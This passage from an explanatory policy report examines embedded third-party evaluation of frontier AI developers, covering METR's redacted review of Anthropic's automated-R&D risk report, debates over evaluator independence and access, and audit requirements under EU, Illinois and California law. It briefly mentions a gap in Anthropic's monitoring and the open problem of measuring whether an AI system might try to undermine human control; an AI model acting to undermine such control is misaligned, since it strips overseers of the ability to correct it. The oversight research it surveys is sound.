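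For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories in its October announcement. Readers therefore need to check each report's terms rather than rely on a company's general promise.

Formal rights seem to be only part of the explanation. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. That review used only the internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on extensive non-public data. When auditors see more, more of their evidence is likely to be too sensitive to publish.

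Deep access still corrected the public record in one important respect. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

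METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low in mid-July. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of the Risk Report would have had little basis for saying so.

In November, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December to share the full report or the evidence the company had removed. White conceded that this would make it hard for outsiders to check METR's findings, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic keeps under review.

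Anthropic's reason is stronger than ordinary trade secrecy, because if the evidence showed competitors how to speed up their research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was investigating. This is a good reason not to publish it, but a weaker one for withholding it from a few people bound to secrecy. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body when a serious concern remains unresolved.

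### Independence and the researchers left outside

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and present only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably exclude METR from the work.

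The November assessment is some evidence against the concern that METR is too close to Anthropic, because METR contradicted the company's public account on a sensitive subject. It does not address METR's lack of legal authority. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, but the US banking regulator keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks under its legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

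An evaluator who shares an office with the same people for a year may also become hesitant to embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff between reviews, or having the evaluator's colleagues who work elsewhere check the findings. Rotation requires new people to learn the company's systems and exposes its secrets to more people. Checks by colleagues elsewhere also create a security risk if those colleagues need to see the evidence.

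Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. The two groups find different things. METR's staff found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring while working inside the company, while Labunets and colleagues found that Google's training reports leaked information by using a service open to ordinary customers. A developer that used its embedded team as a reason to restrict everyone else's access could miss problems that outsiders would find. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

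Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Accountants can audit a company in private because their profession has settled rules for what counts as a correct account. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and Cotra argues that they cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements whose evidence nobody else can examine. This objection applies even when evaluators are honest and independent, and adding more embedded teams would not answer it unless those teams could publish more of what they saw.

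### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to using qualified independent external evaluators. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a company that refuses. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect any trade secrets they obtain. Under the Act's original timetable, the powers to evaluate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026. They belong to the regulator, so a private auditor cannot use them to demand access.

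In the US, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with the law, which is a different question from whether their models are dangerous.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It also requires them to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues write that the definition is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in. It mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's models were being evaluated during the break-in.

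Some bills in Congress would require frontier companies to undergo audits, but these were still proposals in late November 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge by companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore depend mainly on their contracts for access. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling access rights before work begins, so that a developer cannot withdraw them when an auditor finds something awkward. They also suggest that the developer promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and that the contract preserve evaluators' right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. A developer could still protect its secrets by making the promise not to sue conditional on the evaluator following the security rules.
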